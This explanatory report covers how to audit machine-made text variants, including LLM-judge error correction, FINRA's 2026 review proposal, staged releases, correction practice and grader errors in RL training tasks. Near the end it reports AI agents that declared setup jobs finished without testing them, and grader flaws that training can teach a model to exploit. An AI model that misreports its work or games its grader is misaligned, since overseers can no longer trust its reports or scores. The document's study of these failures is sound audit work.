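Suppose an LLM judge checks the hospital's 10,000 reworded letters and flags 600. The resulting error rate of 6% includes false alarms and leaves out the errors that the judge missed. A careful reader can correct for both by checking a random sample of the flagged letters and another of the passed letters:

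| Judge's verdict | Letters | Letters read | Found wrong | Estimated wrong letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 100 | 70 | 600 × 0.70 = 420 |
| Passed | 9,400 | 300 | 3 | 9,400 × 0.01 = 94 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 73 | 514 |

The corrected error rate is 5.1%. The standard error of the estimated number of wrong letters is the square root of the sum of *N*²*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* over the two groups, where *N* is the number of letters in the group, *n* the number read and *p* the share found wrong. Here it is about 61 letters, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 395 to 633 wrong letters. Reading 400 random letters without a judge would give a standard error of about 110, and matching the precision of the judge-assisted estimate would take about 1,300. Most of the uncertainty comes from the letters the judge passed, where the estimate depends on only three errors.

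The saving is large because this judge is more accurate than the generator. It makes about 274 mistakes (180 false alarms and 94 missed errors), while the generator gets 514 letters wrong. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

The correction also assumes that the letters read are typical of the rest. Suppose the 10,000 letters come from 20 templates with 500 letters each. In every letter from one template, the generator has changed "do not eat" to "try not to eat", and the judge has passed all 500. A random sample of 300 passed letters would include about 16 of them. But to save time, the reader takes 60 passed letters from each of five templates, which leaves a 75% chance of missing the bad template. The reader could then find three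 errors, as before, and again estimate 514 wrong letters, with an interval of 395 to 633, when the true number is about 1,009 (420 + 500 + 1% of the other 8,900 passed letters).

If the bad template is among the five, about 62 of the 300 letters will be wrong, and the estimate rises to roughly 2,360. Reading 15 passed letters from each of the 20 templates takes the same number of checks and is certain to include the bad template. All 15 letters from that template would be wrong, and an estimate calculated template by template would be close to the true figure.

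Xin compared graders with human labels and found a real case of such uneven accuracy. One grader correctly marked 99% of answers that were small numbers, but only 75% of answers that ended with a full stop. A correction based on the small numbers would make the grader look almost perfect on answers ending with a full stop, which it gets wrong a quarter of the time. Kim and colleagues advise measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it evaluates, and the same applies to templates. If the hospital adds a template in April, someone has to read letters made from it before applying March's correction to them.

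## Deciding who approves the template, the variant or only a sample

Reading more letters takes time, so the hospital has to decide whose approval a letter needs before it goes out. A person can approve every finished letter, or approve the template and let the letters go out unread. The hospital can also set rules for which letters a person must read first, and check only a sample of the rest. If reading a letter takes a minute, the options look roughly like this:

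| Approach | What a person reads | Time for 10,000 letters | What is likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every item | Each finished letter | About 167 hours | Errors that tired readers overlook |
| Approve the template | The source text and its rules | Up to a day | Bad values, and anything that changed after approval |
| Review by risk | 500 letters, some chosen for their risk and some at random | About 8 hours | Rare errors in letters that nobody thought risky |

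US brokerage firms already work under rules that combine these approaches. Their regulator is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. In 2026 FINRA proposed relying much less on approving every item, partly because firms now use AI to write to customers.

### Approval inside the firm

FINRA's Rule 2210 sorts a firm's written communications by audience (*Regulatory Notice 26-14*, 2026). A *retail communication* goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. *Correspondence* goes to 25 or fewer, and an *institutional communication* goes only to institutional investors. All three must be fair, balanced and free of misleading claims.

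A registered principal, meaning a supervisor with the right licence, must approve most retail communications before the firm uses them. Firms can choose other ways to review the rest, including posts in interactive online forums and communications that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products. FINRA's example of the latter is a commentary on the day's market movements.

Counting recipients makes sense when many customers receive the same text. It is harder to apply when a language model rewords a letter for each of 10,000 customers, because each version has only one reader. FINRA says the category of a chatbot's messages depends on their nature and how many people receive them. An auditor would count the recipients of all the variants together, since a shared error can reach all 10,000 customers even if the wording of each letter differs.

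### Filing with the regulator

Firms must also file certain retail communications with FINRA, whose staff reply with a letter on whether each one meets the standards. Filing is separate from approval by a principal, which must come first. Most filings are due within 10 business days after first use. For a year, new firms must file anything they distribute widely at least 10 days before use.

Filing an advertisement after its first use can limit how long an error stays in use, but cannot prevent it. In 2025 FINRA's staff took an average of 15 business days to review such a filing, so a firm that filed on the last permitted day could have used a misleading advertisement for five weeks before hearing from the regulator. In 2023, when the average review took 38 business days, the firm could have used it for almost ten weeks.

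Under FINRA Rule 2210, a firm that has already filed a template need not file later versions that change only statistics or other non-narrative information. FINRA gives the example of fact sheets for mutual funds with several share classes, each with its own fees and performance. The firm files the sheets for every class of one fund, then only one sheet for each other fund that uses the same format. A firm with 20 funds of four classes each would file 4 + 19 = 23 of its 80 fact sheets.

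A 2016 amendment extended the exclusion to some kinds of narrative. A firm can now update descriptions of market events in the period covered, factual changes in a fund's holdings, and text from the fund's SEC documents, as long as none of it is predictive. For example, the firm could add "The fund sold its bank shares in May" to next quarter's fact sheet without a new filing, but not "bank shares should recover by autumn".

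The exclusion applies only to filing. FINRA sees 23 of the 80 fact sheets, but a principal at the firm still has to approve the other 57 unless a separate exception covers them.

The exclusion works well for the faults that FINRA's staff commonly raise, such as misleading language, inadequate risk warnings and unfair presentation of performance. Many of these are in the fixed wording or the layout, so a reviewer can find them in one fact sheet and the correction will carry over to the others. The exclusion gives little protection against wrong numbers. The AP's report on Netflix used its normal wording, and the figures distorted by the share split were the kind of statistical update that needs no new filing.

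FINRA also does not require firms to refile a communication when only its format changes, such as when they adapt a web page for phones. That is reasonable for a regulator concerned with investment claims. But a format change alone sent Health NZ Waikato's letters to the wrong homes, so firms need their own check of how the finished item looks when it arrives.

Rewording by a language model would be hard to fit into the exclusion, because it changes narrative throughout the text. The exclusion therefore depends on much the same conditions as trusting a template check, namely fixed words and limited changes.

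### What the 24% and 10% measure

FINRA reported how often its staff found faults in the communications that firms had to file from 2023 to 2025. Of the 4,501 filed before use, 24% were noncompliant, compared with 10% of the 172,898 filed after use. These rates don't show that early filing catches more errors or that items filed afterwards are safer, because the rules put different firms and products into the two groups.

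| Filings | Number | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| Before use, from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| Before use, with certain fund rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |
| All filed before use | 4,501 | 24% |
| All filed after use | 172,898 | 10% |

New firms account for 889 of the roughly 1,080 noncompliant filings in the first group. Of the other 3,206 filings in that group, about 190, or 6%, were noncompliant. (Because FINRA rounded the 24%, the true rate for these filings could be anywhere from 5% to 7%.) So among established firms, communications filed before use were noncompliant less often than those filed afterwards. The gap between 24% and 10% mainly reflects the inexperience of new firms.

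Neither group is a random sample of what customers receive. Investment funds dominate the filings made after use. The figures also leave out voluntary filings and everything that firms did not have to file, including quarterly updates under the template exclusion, so the 10% doesn't show how often such updates are wrong. The filings are also concentrated in a few firms. The 593 firms filed an average of 299 communications each, but the median was eight. A large firm's filings probably share templates, writers and principals, so they amount to fewer independent observations than their number suggests.

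Approving every item does not guarantee that every item is sound. A principal has to approve each communication before filing, yet FINRA's staff found something wrong with roughly 18,000 items that a qualified person should already have approved. Some of the faults were technical, and we can't calculate the principals' success rate because FINRA does not report how many errors they had removed beforehand.

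### The proposal to review by risk

In Regulatory Notice 26-14, published in July 2026, FINRA proposed to end the general requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use. Each firm would write its own procedures for deciding which categories need prior approval. A firm that let some go out without it would have to train its staff, document the training, monitor whether staff followed the procedures, and keep evidence of all this for FINRA. Research reports for retail customers would still need prior approval, and a firm could choose to keep approving everything in advance.

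AI was one of FINRA's reasons. Firms had told FINRA that the present rule was hard to apply to AI-generated text, because the required review depends on who receives a message and whether it promotes anything. The speed and volume of AI output make the rule even harder to apply. Some commenters also thought that requiring a person's approval did not fit with using AI to review communications.

The proposal lists eight factors for firms to consider, including the complexity of the product, the qualifications of whoever prepared the text, whether it contains a recommendation or performance data, how the firm distributes it, and any earlier problems with similar communications. The list is open-ended, and an auditor of machine-made text would want to add the number of items that share a template or generator. A routine notice about account fees may score low on most of the eight factors, but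 if one faulty rule produces 200,000 such notices, the total harm could exceed that of a bad advertisement for a complex product.

The factor about earlier problems also needs care, since CrowdStrike's template had four successful releases behind it when the faulty one went out.

FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection, because content standards would stay the same and firms would still be responsible for meeting them. That argument addresses who is to blame for a misleading message more fully than whether a customer will receive one. FINRA discusses the trade-off more openly for a related change, which would let firms file certain fund rankings and comparisons after use instead of before. It acknowledges that more investors might act on false or misleading information before anyone corrects it, but considers the risk low because only 13% of these filings were noncompliant.

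By contrast, the proposal would extend review for new firms. The year in which they must file material before using it now starts when they join FINRA, and about 60% of those that filed in their first year waited at least 91 business days to do so. FINRA would instead start the year at the first filing, so the group with the 69% rate would get a full year of review.

The notice also includes a question about how firms handle messages whose content software produces without human involvement, such as account balances, price alerts and receipts. These are plainly variants of templates. Approving each one individually would be absurd, but a wrong label in the template for margin notices could mislead every customer who receives one.

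### What the commenters wanted

Several people who do this work welcomed the proposal. Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal, argued that retail communications vary in risk and that firms should put their reviewers where they do the most good. The reservations were mostly about how a firm would know it was doing enough.

Writing as a specialist in the risks of financial models, Gupta (2026) argues in *Re: Regulatory Notice 26-14* that when a model drafts ten thousand messages, reviewing any one of them is "theater", and supervision has to move "from the message to the model". Gupta says a firm should test the model before use for faults that Rule 2210 prohibits, such as misleading performance claims and missing warnings. The firm should then monitor live output, send high-risk messages to a person, and have people independent of the department that uses the system assess it.

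"Theater" is too strong a word when an error is in every message, though it is fair when the error appears only under rare conditions. The testing would also have to cover the template and the data, since a sound model can faithfully reword a wrong fasting time.

Collins supported the change but saw a practical difficulty. A firm that has to sort communications by risk would need to know whether someone must read each one to sort it, or whether the firm can rely on a documented sampling method. It would also need to know how FINRA would judge whether the sampling was adequate. Collins listed communications made from approved templates among the areas that need guidance.

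For ordinary templates, a firm can avoid reading everything by sorting on what it knows before the text exists, such as the template, the slot values and the recipient. The hospital could do the same:

| What happens | Who must approve before letters go out |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the template's wording | The manager |
| A clinic joins, or a fasting time is not on the approved list | The manager and the clinic |
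| The supplier replaces the language model | A person who has read a new sample of its letters |
| A letter for a patient with diabetes is ready | A nurse, who reads that letter |
| Any other letter passes the automatic checks | Nobody, but it may be in the sample |

A template's risk category is a less reliable guide to who should approve a variant when a language model writes the final text, because the model can change the category. Suppose a brokerage has a model reword a factual notice about a savings product, and the model adds that customers "can't go wrong". The data are the same, but the notice now promotes the product. The firm would need to check every finished text automatically, even if a person reads only the flagged ones.

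Arroyave, who used to build compliance systems at a brokerage, objected that the proposal's standard of "reasonably designed" procedures is not clearly defined. Firms acting in good faith could adopt very different methods and learn which one FINRA preferred only when it took action against them. Arroyave also wanted rules for AI that reviews messages, including a record of which model version assessed each message and monitoring of false alarms and misses. Without such rules, a faulty AI reviewer could miss problems unnoticed while the firm still met the formal requirements. This concern is consistent with evidence that LLM judges can repeatedly pass the same kind of error.

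Arroyave also argued that language models cannot reliably interpret slang such as "we killed that trade", so a person should read ambiguous messages. The letter gives examples but no test results, and a firm could easily measure how reliably a model interprets the firm's own messages. The letter also makes the more basic point that no reviewer can examine a message the firm didn't store. If a firm archives its emails but not its staff's posts on a new social network, even a random sample of the archive will miss every error in the posts.

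The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT, 2026) focused on who counts as the preparer of a machine-made text. It wanted firms to assess the qualifications of the person who performed or supervised the validation, and to record that person's name. It warned that firms might otherwise assess the qualifications of "whoever pressed the button". The council, which issues professional credentials, disclosed that it could benefit from rules that give weight to them. Its suggestion is still useful, but an auditor would also need to know whether the named person had approved the template, the model or the finished message.

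A year before the notice appeared, NASAA (2025), the North American association of state regulators, responded to FINRA's wider review of its rules. It asked FINRA to keep any modernisation "narrow and targeted" and to put investor protection first.

FINRA accepted comments until 11 September 2026, and a change to the rule would also need the SEC's approval. The SEC has approved two other FINRA proposals that are easy to confuse with this one. The first concerns bulk orders, which an investment adviser places as a single trade and then divides among clients. FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026) announced in September that firms no longer need a principal's approval when the adviser's instructions for dividing the order arrive late. FINRA similarly reasoned that such approval has limited use in an automated environment. The second amends Rule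 2210 to let firms show customers targeted returns, according to Almazora's *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (2026). Neither change ends the requirement to approve retail communications before use.

### Testing an automated control once

Financial auditors have long accepted a single test in place of many for some controls. Suppose a company pays an invoice only if it matches an order and a delivery record. If clerks do the matching, the auditor has to examine invoices from across the year, because clerks may be more careful at some times than others. If software does it, the auditor can test one invoice that matches and one that doesn't, then confirm that nobody has changed the program.

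According to International Standard on Auditing 330, computer processing is consistent, so an automated control should keep working the same way unless someone changes the program or the tables and files it relies on. The US standard AS 2201 allows auditors to carry a test result forward to later years if the control has not changed and the company's safeguards over its programs still work.

"Once" here means once for each case the program treats differently. CrowdStrike's software handled a wildcard and a specific pattern differently, so each needed its own test. The condition about tables matters just as much to the hospital, because an empty fasting time can enter the database without any change to the letter program.

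A generative model is not consistent enough to justify a single test, because it can produce different outputs from nearly identical inputs, or even from the same input. Keeping the same model version prevents the supplier from changing the model unnoticed, but does not remove this variation.

The single test is still useful for the ordinary code around the model. A program that blocks any letter with an altered telephone number does the same thing every time, so the hospital can test it with one correct letter and one for each kind of alteration. The same is true of the code that sends letters for diabetes patients to a nurse. FINRA expects firms to keep monitoring generative AI tools, including those that review messages, after the initial tests.

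### The EU's exemption for reviewed text

In the European Union, whether a text needs a label can also depend on human review. Article 50(4) of the 2024 AI Act requires organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or alter text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty, which would cover an AI-written news report about an earthquake but not the hospital's private letters.

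The Act requires that the content itself has undergone human review, but it does not define that review or mention templates or samples. A publisher whose editors read each finished article therefore has the clearest claim to the exemption. If editors approve a source article and a model then rewrites it for ten audiences, nobody has reviewed the ten texts that readers see. Under the Act's wording, approving the source would be a weak basis for leaving out the label. If editors also read two of the ten, it would still be unclear whether the other eight qualify for the exemption.

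Traditional templates may not need the exemption. The Act's introductory recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which probably describes the slot-filling Lede AI used for its sports reports. Whether a template check is enough is therefore mainly a question about text that a model has rewritten, which is also the text such a check covers least.

The exemption also depends on whether someone reviewed the text, not on whether they caught the errors. Reporters at the Sacramento Bee reviewed the article that mixed up different women's experiences. If the EU rule had applied to their newspaper, that review could have allowed the paper to publish the article with the mistake and without an AI label.

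## Releasing in stages and correcting every affected variant

Some errors will get past whoever approves the hospital's letters. The hospital can limit the harm by sending a few letters first and allowing time for problems to be reported before sending the rest. If it has also recorded how it made each letter, staff can use one patient's complaint to find every other letter with the same fault.

### A small first group and a wait

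Software companies often release updates in stages. They call the first stage a *canary release*, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes giving the new version to a small share of users for a limited time while the others, the control group, keep the old one. If the new version causes clearly more errors, the engineers stop and restore the old one. Otherwise they release the new version more widely.

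In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of the traffic, so it adds one percentage point to the overall error rate (0.20 × 0.05). The small share protects users, but it also makes the fault easy to overlook in the overall figures, so engineers have to count errors separately for each version. A hospital trying out a new letter would likewise need to know which version each complaining patient had received. It should also send both versions during the same weeks, because if it changed every letter in January and compared complaints with December's, it could not separate the effect of the letter from that of the holidays.

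The wait has to be long enough for people to run into the error. According to Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, a typical release at Amazon's cloud business waits at least one hour after each very small trial, at least 12 hours after the first regional stage, and at least two to four hours after each later one. It can also wait for a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to a particular function, because errors won't show up if nobody uses the new code. Letters need a far longer wait, because a patient may not read the fasting instruction closely until the evening before the appointment. The hospital would have to wait until most of the first group had attended.

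Staff should write the rule for stopping before the first letter goes out, when nobody has a reason to explain complaints away. Google warns that an overly strict rule will stop good releases, and operators may start to ignore the alarms. A loose rule lets bad releases through. The hospital could stop the release after one confirmed wrong instruction, and pause it to investigate if patients with the new letter phone twice as often as the control group.

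Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* explains that a small first group is best at revealing obvious harm, such as a crash rate five times the usual one. According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Other checks are still needed for the remaining three quarters.

### How likely a warning is

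Suppose 1% of the 10,000 letters are wrong, and the hospital posts 100 random letters, then 1,000, then the remaining 8,900. The chance that the first 100 include at least one wrong letter is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. But the hospital gets a warning only if someone notices the error and reports it. If that happens with one wrong letter in ten, each letter posted has a 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1% chance of producing a warning. The chance of at least one warning is about 10% after 100 letters (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and 67% after 1,100.

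| Faulty letters that someone reports | Chance of a warning after 100 letters | Chance of a warning after 1,100 letters |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Half | 39% | 99.6% |
| One in ten | 10% | 67% |
| One in 100 | 1% | 10% |

If one in ten wrong letters is reported, a lack of reports after the first 100 letters is very weak evidence that the flaw is absent, because the hospital would receive none 90% of the time even with the flaw present. A third of the time, it would still have received none after 1,100 letters and would go on to post about 89 more wrong letters.

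Raising the reporting rate can help more than enlarging the group. If staff phoned the first 100 patients and went through the letter with each, they would have up to a 63% chance of finding the error. Waiting for complaints about 1,100 letters would give only a slightly better chance, and on average 11 patients would have received a wrong letter instead of one.

A reporting rate of one in ten is realistic. Slate described a study of ten US newspapers in which the journalism researcher Scott Maier asked a source from each of 3,600 stories to check the story for factual errors. About 69% replied, and they found errors in 1,220 stories. Only 130 sources had asked for a correction, or about 11% of the number of faulty stories. The sources had first-hand knowledge of the events, so ordinary readers would probably report even fewer errors.

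A report also has to reach someone who acts on it. The 130 requests produced four corrections. Yet *Our process for online corrections needs serious correcting* (Maier, 2009) reports that most US editors and reporters believed a correction "always" follows a detected error. Before starting a staged release, the hospital should therefore name someone to read the complaints and give that person the power to stop the mailing.

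### Conditions that the first group never meets

These probabilities assume that the flaw can appear in the first group. On 29 May 2025, Google Cloud began releasing new code for checking customers' usage limits, one region at a time, and nothing failed. According to the company's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the faulty part of the code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the system. Google's databases copied it worldwide within seconds, and the code crashed in every region.

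Google had released the code in stages, but had not done the same with the data that triggered the fault. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the company said that a feature flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. A feature flag is a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects at a time, starting with their own.

The hospital would have the same problem if the eye clinic, with its empty fasting slot, joined after the letter had passed every stage. Letters with new slot values therefore need their own small first group. When the template itself is new, the first group should include a letter for every clinic and every fasting time, as well as some letters chosen at random.

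### What a lineage record has to hold

After a complaint, staff need to know which other letters could have the same fault. Within days of its faulty 2024 update, CrowdStrike published three conditions that defined which computers were at risk: they ran version 7.11 or later of its Windows software, were online during a particular 78 minutes, and received the update. An office can search its letters in the same way if it keeps a *lineage record*, a log of how it made each variant and where each one went.

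| What to record for each letter | Example of a fault it helps to trace |
|---|---|
| Template version | Someone changed the telephone number on 3 March |
| Slot values, their source and the time of copying | A clinic's database gave fasting times in minutes |
| Generator version, instructions and settings | A language model turned "do not eat" into "try not to eat" |
| Checker version, verdict and objections | A checker accepted a 360-hour fast |
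| Finished text and layout | The wrong address showed through the envelope window |
| Recipient, date and release stage | A patient still has the wrong instruction |
| Every other place that received a copy | A family doctor's files still contain the old letter |

The record should contain the slot values themselves, not just a link to the database. If a clinic corrects its fasting time from "360" to "6" on Tuesday, the link will show "6" even for a letter sent on Monday with "360".

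Google's principles for releasing software include reproducible builds, which means the same inputs should give the same output a week later. A program that fills slots can meet this standard, so staff can recreate any letter from its inputs. For letters that a language model has reworded, the hospital has to keep the finished text as well.

Copies are easy to lose track of. Poynter (2018) counted 149 corrections on the Associated Press website in one month and found uncorrected original versions of more than half of the stories. A news agency can quickly correct its own page, but other outlets may have already published the story, and the agency has to know which ones to tell.

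### From one complaint to every affected letter

Suppose a patient reports one of the 20 letters with the 360-hour fast, which a clerk had entered in minutes. The hospital could proceed as follows:

1. **Stop the family.** Staff hold every unsent letter made from the template, including those for other clinics, because they don't yet know how far the fault extends. They phone patients with appointments in the next few days without waiting for a repair.
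2. **Reproduce the error.** They fill the same version of the template with the same values and see whether "360" appears again. A language model may make a mistake only occasionally. If it does so in 5% of runs, 20 runs will miss the mistake 36% of the time, and staff need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.
3. **Locate the stage.** They compare what went into each stage with what came out. Here 360 is already in the clinic's record, so the template and the generator worked as intended.
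4. **Search for the cause.** A search for "360" finds the 20 letters. But if the clerk also entered a four-hour fast as 240 for another clinic, that search misses it. Staff need to look up every fasting time over 24 hours and everything else the clerk entered.
5. **Repair the source.** They correct the records and add a rule that blocks any letter with a fasting time over 24 hours. If they corrected only the letters, the next mailing would contain the same error.
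6. **Regenerate the letters.** They make new versions of all the affected letters, mark the old ones as withdrawn, and tell patients which one to follow.
7. **Draw a fresh sample.** They read new random letters that nobody consulted while planning the repair, as well as the regenerated ones.

The last step is necessary even though the 20 regenerated letters will all look right. Those letters are a good test of whether the repair fixed the reported error, but they can't be used to check whether the search missed a related error or whether the new rule blocks letters for a procedure that does require a longer fast.

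### X-Coder's audit and the sample it still needs

An audit from January 2026 shows how important that fresh sample is. Models wrote about 200,000 tasks for *X-Coder*, a project that trains language models to solve programming-contest problems. Each task comes with test inputs and their expected outputs, called *test labels*. Several machine-written programs ran on each input, and the most common output became its label.

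In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had people check 150 randomly drawn tasks, and the labels were wrong in 19 of them (12.7%). Of the wrong labels, 94% were in tasks that called for a function instead of a complete program, did not specify how to read input or print output, and had tests whose expected output was empty. Presumably the candidate programs defined the function and printed nothing, so their outputs matched.

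This looks like a conditional error. About 15% of X-Coder's tasks were in a style that asks for a function, so a sample of 150 would include about 22 of them. The pattern accounts for roughly 18 faulty tasks, so it may have affected most tasks in that style. An earlier test of the voting method did not reveal this. Voting among eight programs had produced the right label about 95% of the time on 500 existing contest problems with known answers.

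Wu and colleagues then added a filter that rejects the pattern automatically. If it removed exactly those cases, the error rate would fall to 12.7% × 0.06, or about 0.8%. In the audited sample, that is roughly one faulty task among the remaining 132.

The 0.8% error rate is calculated, and Wu and colleagues report no new sample to test it. One error in 132 tasks is compatible with a true rate as high as 3.5% at the 95% confidence level. The whole collection would contain about 1,400 faulty tasks at 0.8% and about 6,200 at 3.5%.

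Even 3.5% may be too low, because the filter was based on cases found in the same 150 tasks and is bound to work on those cases. Other tasks with the same underlying problem might have "None" or a blank line as their label, which a search for empty outputs could miss. The filter might also reject sound tasks in which printing nothing is the right answer, so an auditor should read some of the rejected tasks too.

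By the usual formula, a new sample of 299 tasks with no errors would support a claim that at most 1% are faulty. But if the true error rate is 0.8%, a sample of that size has only a 9% chance of containing no errors. A sample of 500 would contain about four errors on average, and finding four would give a 95% interval for the error rate of 0.2% to 2.0%.

A new sample would also show which other defects remain after the filter. In the original audit, 10% of the tasks were not well defined, and 12.7% had a wrong stored solution. Some of these tasks may have had empty outputs, in which case the filter removed them too. Wu and colleagues warn against treating their automatic verification as proof that a task is correct.

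### Correcting, notifying or withdrawing

Once staff know which variants are wrong, they still have to deal with the copies people have already seen. Online newsrooms normally correct the story and add an editor's note at the top or bottom, as the Concord Monitor (2025) described. Most later readers then get the right information, but people who have already read the story may never return to it. A correction like this is enough for a wrong football score, but a hospital that gave out a wrong fasting time has to contact every affected patient, even if it has already corrected its website.

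A good correction note states what was wrong. The New York Times once admitted that a remark it had attributed to a Canadian politician was an AI-generated summary of his views, which the tool had presented as a quotation (CJR reprinted the note). Another editor reading that note would know to check every other quotation that came through such a tool. The Columbus Dispatch's catch-all note on its Lede AI reports gave editors nothing specific to check. Bend Bulletin's *Gannett halts AI-written sports recaps after readers mocked the stories* (2023) reports that other Gannett papers used the same note.

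Some newsrooms have removed errors without a note. The Sacramento Bee silently deleted a line about sexual assault allegations, which CJR considered an apparent violation of the policy set by the paper's owner. Politico's staff union alleged that management had quietly removed errors from AI-written summaries of political events, according to Talking Biz News. Silent removal also harms the audit, because nobody can count or trace errors that leave no record.

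CNET's experience is a strong argument for checking the whole family. After a complaint about one article, CNET reviewed all 77 articles in its AI trial and corrected 41, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. If it had fixed only the reported article, at least 40 others would have stayed wrong. The editor-in-chief said that only a small number needed substantial corrections. The rest had minor problems, such as incomplete company names.

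Besides the notices on articles under review, CNET added a note to each corrected article explaining the change, and it paused the tool until it felt confident that its process would prevent further errors (CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*). That condition is vague, and a maximum error rate in a fresh sample would have been easier to test.

Bloomberg introduced AI-written article summaries in January 2025 and had corrected at least three dozen by the end of March, according to a New York Times count that Roush (2025) reported in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries*. It dealt with the summaries one at a time, removing some and leaving notices in their place, and kept the product running. Bloomberg said that 99% of the summaries met its standards (The Washington Times, 2025).

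Removing single items is reasonable if the errors are rare and unrelated. But at least two of Bloomberg's faulty summaries involved the timing of tariffs. One gave a wrong date, and another gave a date without attribution. This may be a coincidence, but it is enough reason to search the other summaries for dates. The 99% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing whether someone checked a random sample or only counted the errors people had noticed.

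Withdrawing the whole family makes sense when nobody can tell the sound variants from the faulty ones, or when waiting for a review could hurt someone. Politico agreed to shut down a tool that wrote policy reports and not to revive its live summaries (NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*). It did so after an arbitrator found that it had broken its union contract, so the case does not show what error rate would be enough to justify withdrawal. The arbitrator also found that Politico had published the summaries without human editing and outside its normal content system, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Variants published that way can easily miss the correction procedure that covers everything else.

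A withdrawn page can stay online so that anyone who follows an old link finds out why its content is gone. When the Mississippi Free Press discovered that an opinion column was AI-written and its author was not who they claimed to be, it replaced the text with an editor's note (Press Gazette).

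## Auditing machine-made training tasks for AI models

Deleting a faulty training task after a language model has trained on it does much less good than withdrawing a faulty article, because the model keeps what it learned. Developers also produce more of these tasks than anyone could read (POSEIDON has 97,659), so an auditor again has to rely on samples, automated checkers and checks of the source.

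### How a model learns from its grader

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The task usually comes inside an *environment*, which *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines as a dynamic system that simulates a real-world scenario and lets a model interact with it. An environment might contain a broken program, an instruction to repair it, and a grader that runs tests on the result.

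When training compares a group of attempts at the same task, each attempt's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the two passing attempts and less likely to produce that of the other six. If the grader wrongly accepts a third attempt, all three get an advantage of about 1.3, and the model learns as much from the wrong attempt as from either correct one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores.

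Unlike a wrong line in a letter, a grader's mistakes can become more frequent during training. The hospital's 360-hour fast is in 20 letters, and that number stays the same however many people read them. But if a grader accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training can lead the model to produce more of those answers, and the grader then makes the same mistake more often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of grader errors. In one study, a grader that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% when a stronger model wrote them. An error rate measured before training may therefore be far too low by the end.

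What a model learns from one family of tasks can also affect its work on others. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained models that work by typing commands into a computer. Training on tasks from only two of eight subject areas raised the share of new tasks solved from 32.3% to 49.2%, compared with 53.9% after training on all eight. The models' working habits also changed in the areas they hadn't trained on. This is useful when the habit is checking one's results, but a bad habit learned from a weak grader could presumably spread in the same way.

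### From 30 designs to 1,877 tasks

In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built an environment about faults in AI model training. Each task shows a broken configuration and extracts from its logs, and the model has to name the fault, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings. A program generates 1,877 tasks (about 63 per archetype) from 30 "archetypes", which are effectively templates. Another program recalculates the right values and gives partial credit, without an LLM judge.

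One of the quantities is the batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update. If a configuration has 8 processors that each handle 4 examples at a time, and the model updates after 16 rounds, the batch size is 8 × 4 × 16 = 512. If the grader's formula left out the 16 rounds, it would reward the answer 32 and reject 512. Every task made from that archetype would have the same error, and the model would learn the wrong formula.

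Correctly graded tasks can still be of little use for training. Sagtani and Garg first trained a small model on worked solutions, which raised its average score on the harder tasks from 0.309 to 0.828. Reinforcement learning then added 0.2 points out of 100, too little to distinguish from zero. On most tasks the model had not mastered, its three answers all received the same score, so there was little difference between scores to learn from.

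Language models can also write the designs. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) made more than 10,000 tasks for 200 software applications. An expensive AI agent wrote and ran a few seed tasks for each application, and a cheaper model used them as examples to write the others. All tasks for one application share the same installation and configuration scripts, so a script that loads the wrong scans into a radiology program affects every task about those scans.

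The agents that set up the software often used placeholder data, left a program on the wrong screen or declared the job finished without testing it. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore had a separate audit agent check screenshots and logs against a checklist, so that approval did not depend on the first agent's report. Both agents were versions of Claude Opus and may have tended to miss the same errors, but a screenshot of a crashed program is harder to misjudge than a written claim that the program works.

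### Random grader errors

How much a grader's mistakes matter depends largely on whether the model can learn to cause them. Random errors reverse scores by chance, whatever the answer, while *systematic* errors depend on something in the task or the answer, such as the answer's format.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied random errors using MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. They trained models on 374 problems and evaluated them on 90 others with the correct tests. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to swap passes and failures in all the test results for a whole group of answers.

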